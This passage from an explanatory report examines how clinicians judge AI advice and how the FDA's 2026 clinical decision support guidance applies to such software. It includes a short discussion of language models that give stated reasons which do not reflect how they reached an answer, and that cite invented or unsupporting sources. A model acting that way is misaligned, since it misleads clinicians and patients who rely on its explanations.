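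The teams' error rate on questions they answered jointly with the AI fell from 28 to 18 per cent over successive rounds. Some of this improvement may have come from practice at the game rather than better judgement of the AI. The nurses and physicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues also got immediate feedback but showed no sign of becoming better at catching errors. Neither group saw a summary of the system's results for different kinds of question or patient, so neither study tested whether a hospital would help clinicians by providing one.

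### What the FDA expects clinicians to see

In the United States, the information that developers provide depends partly on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regards their software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, explains which advisory software falls outside that definition. In a version dated 29 January, the FDA lists four conditions set by law:

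- The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It must display, analyse or print medical information.
- It must support or make recommendations to a health professional.
- It must let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Under FDA guidance, a program that reads X-rays is a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that, much like MYCIN, suggests an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The guidance is not legally binding. It describes how software can stay outside device regulation and does not create a general duty to inform clinicians.

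According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA's recommendation for the last condition is that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the kinds of patient and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review also lists data quality and the system's limitations. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds relevant facts about the patient and other knowns and unknowns.

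Most of these items describe the system as a whole. A doctor might learn from them that the developers never tested it on pregnant women, but not whether today's recommendation is wrong. Information about what is unknown for a particular patient could be more useful. If the screen showed that the latest blood test was three days old and that no kidney result was available, the doctor would know what to check.

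Language models don't clearly meet the last condition, and according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the guidance doesn't address AI. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on legal liability for misdiagnosis, argues that such models fail the condition if regulators take it seriously. A model bases its advice on a long series of probabilities that no doctor could usefully inspect. The reasons it writes are more generated text, not a record of how it reached the answer, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim.

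This is a good objection to treating a model's stated reasons as its actual reasons. But a doctor can look up a dose in a reliable reference, and rely on that reference, without knowing how the model arrived at the dose. The condition seems achievable for claims a doctor can check this way, though physicians who used CORA sometimes misjudged whether a cited passage supported an answer.

Independent review also takes time. According to Covington, the FDA holds that software used for time-critical decisions might not allow such review. For example, the FDA would take a lenient approach to some software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events, but would regulate it as a device if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. This makes sense, because a doctor with no time to check the advice has to depend on the system's track record, which someone else should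 have examined beforehand. Covington notes that the FDA has not settled which decisions count as time-critical. On a busy ward, a doctor may not have time to review even routine advice.
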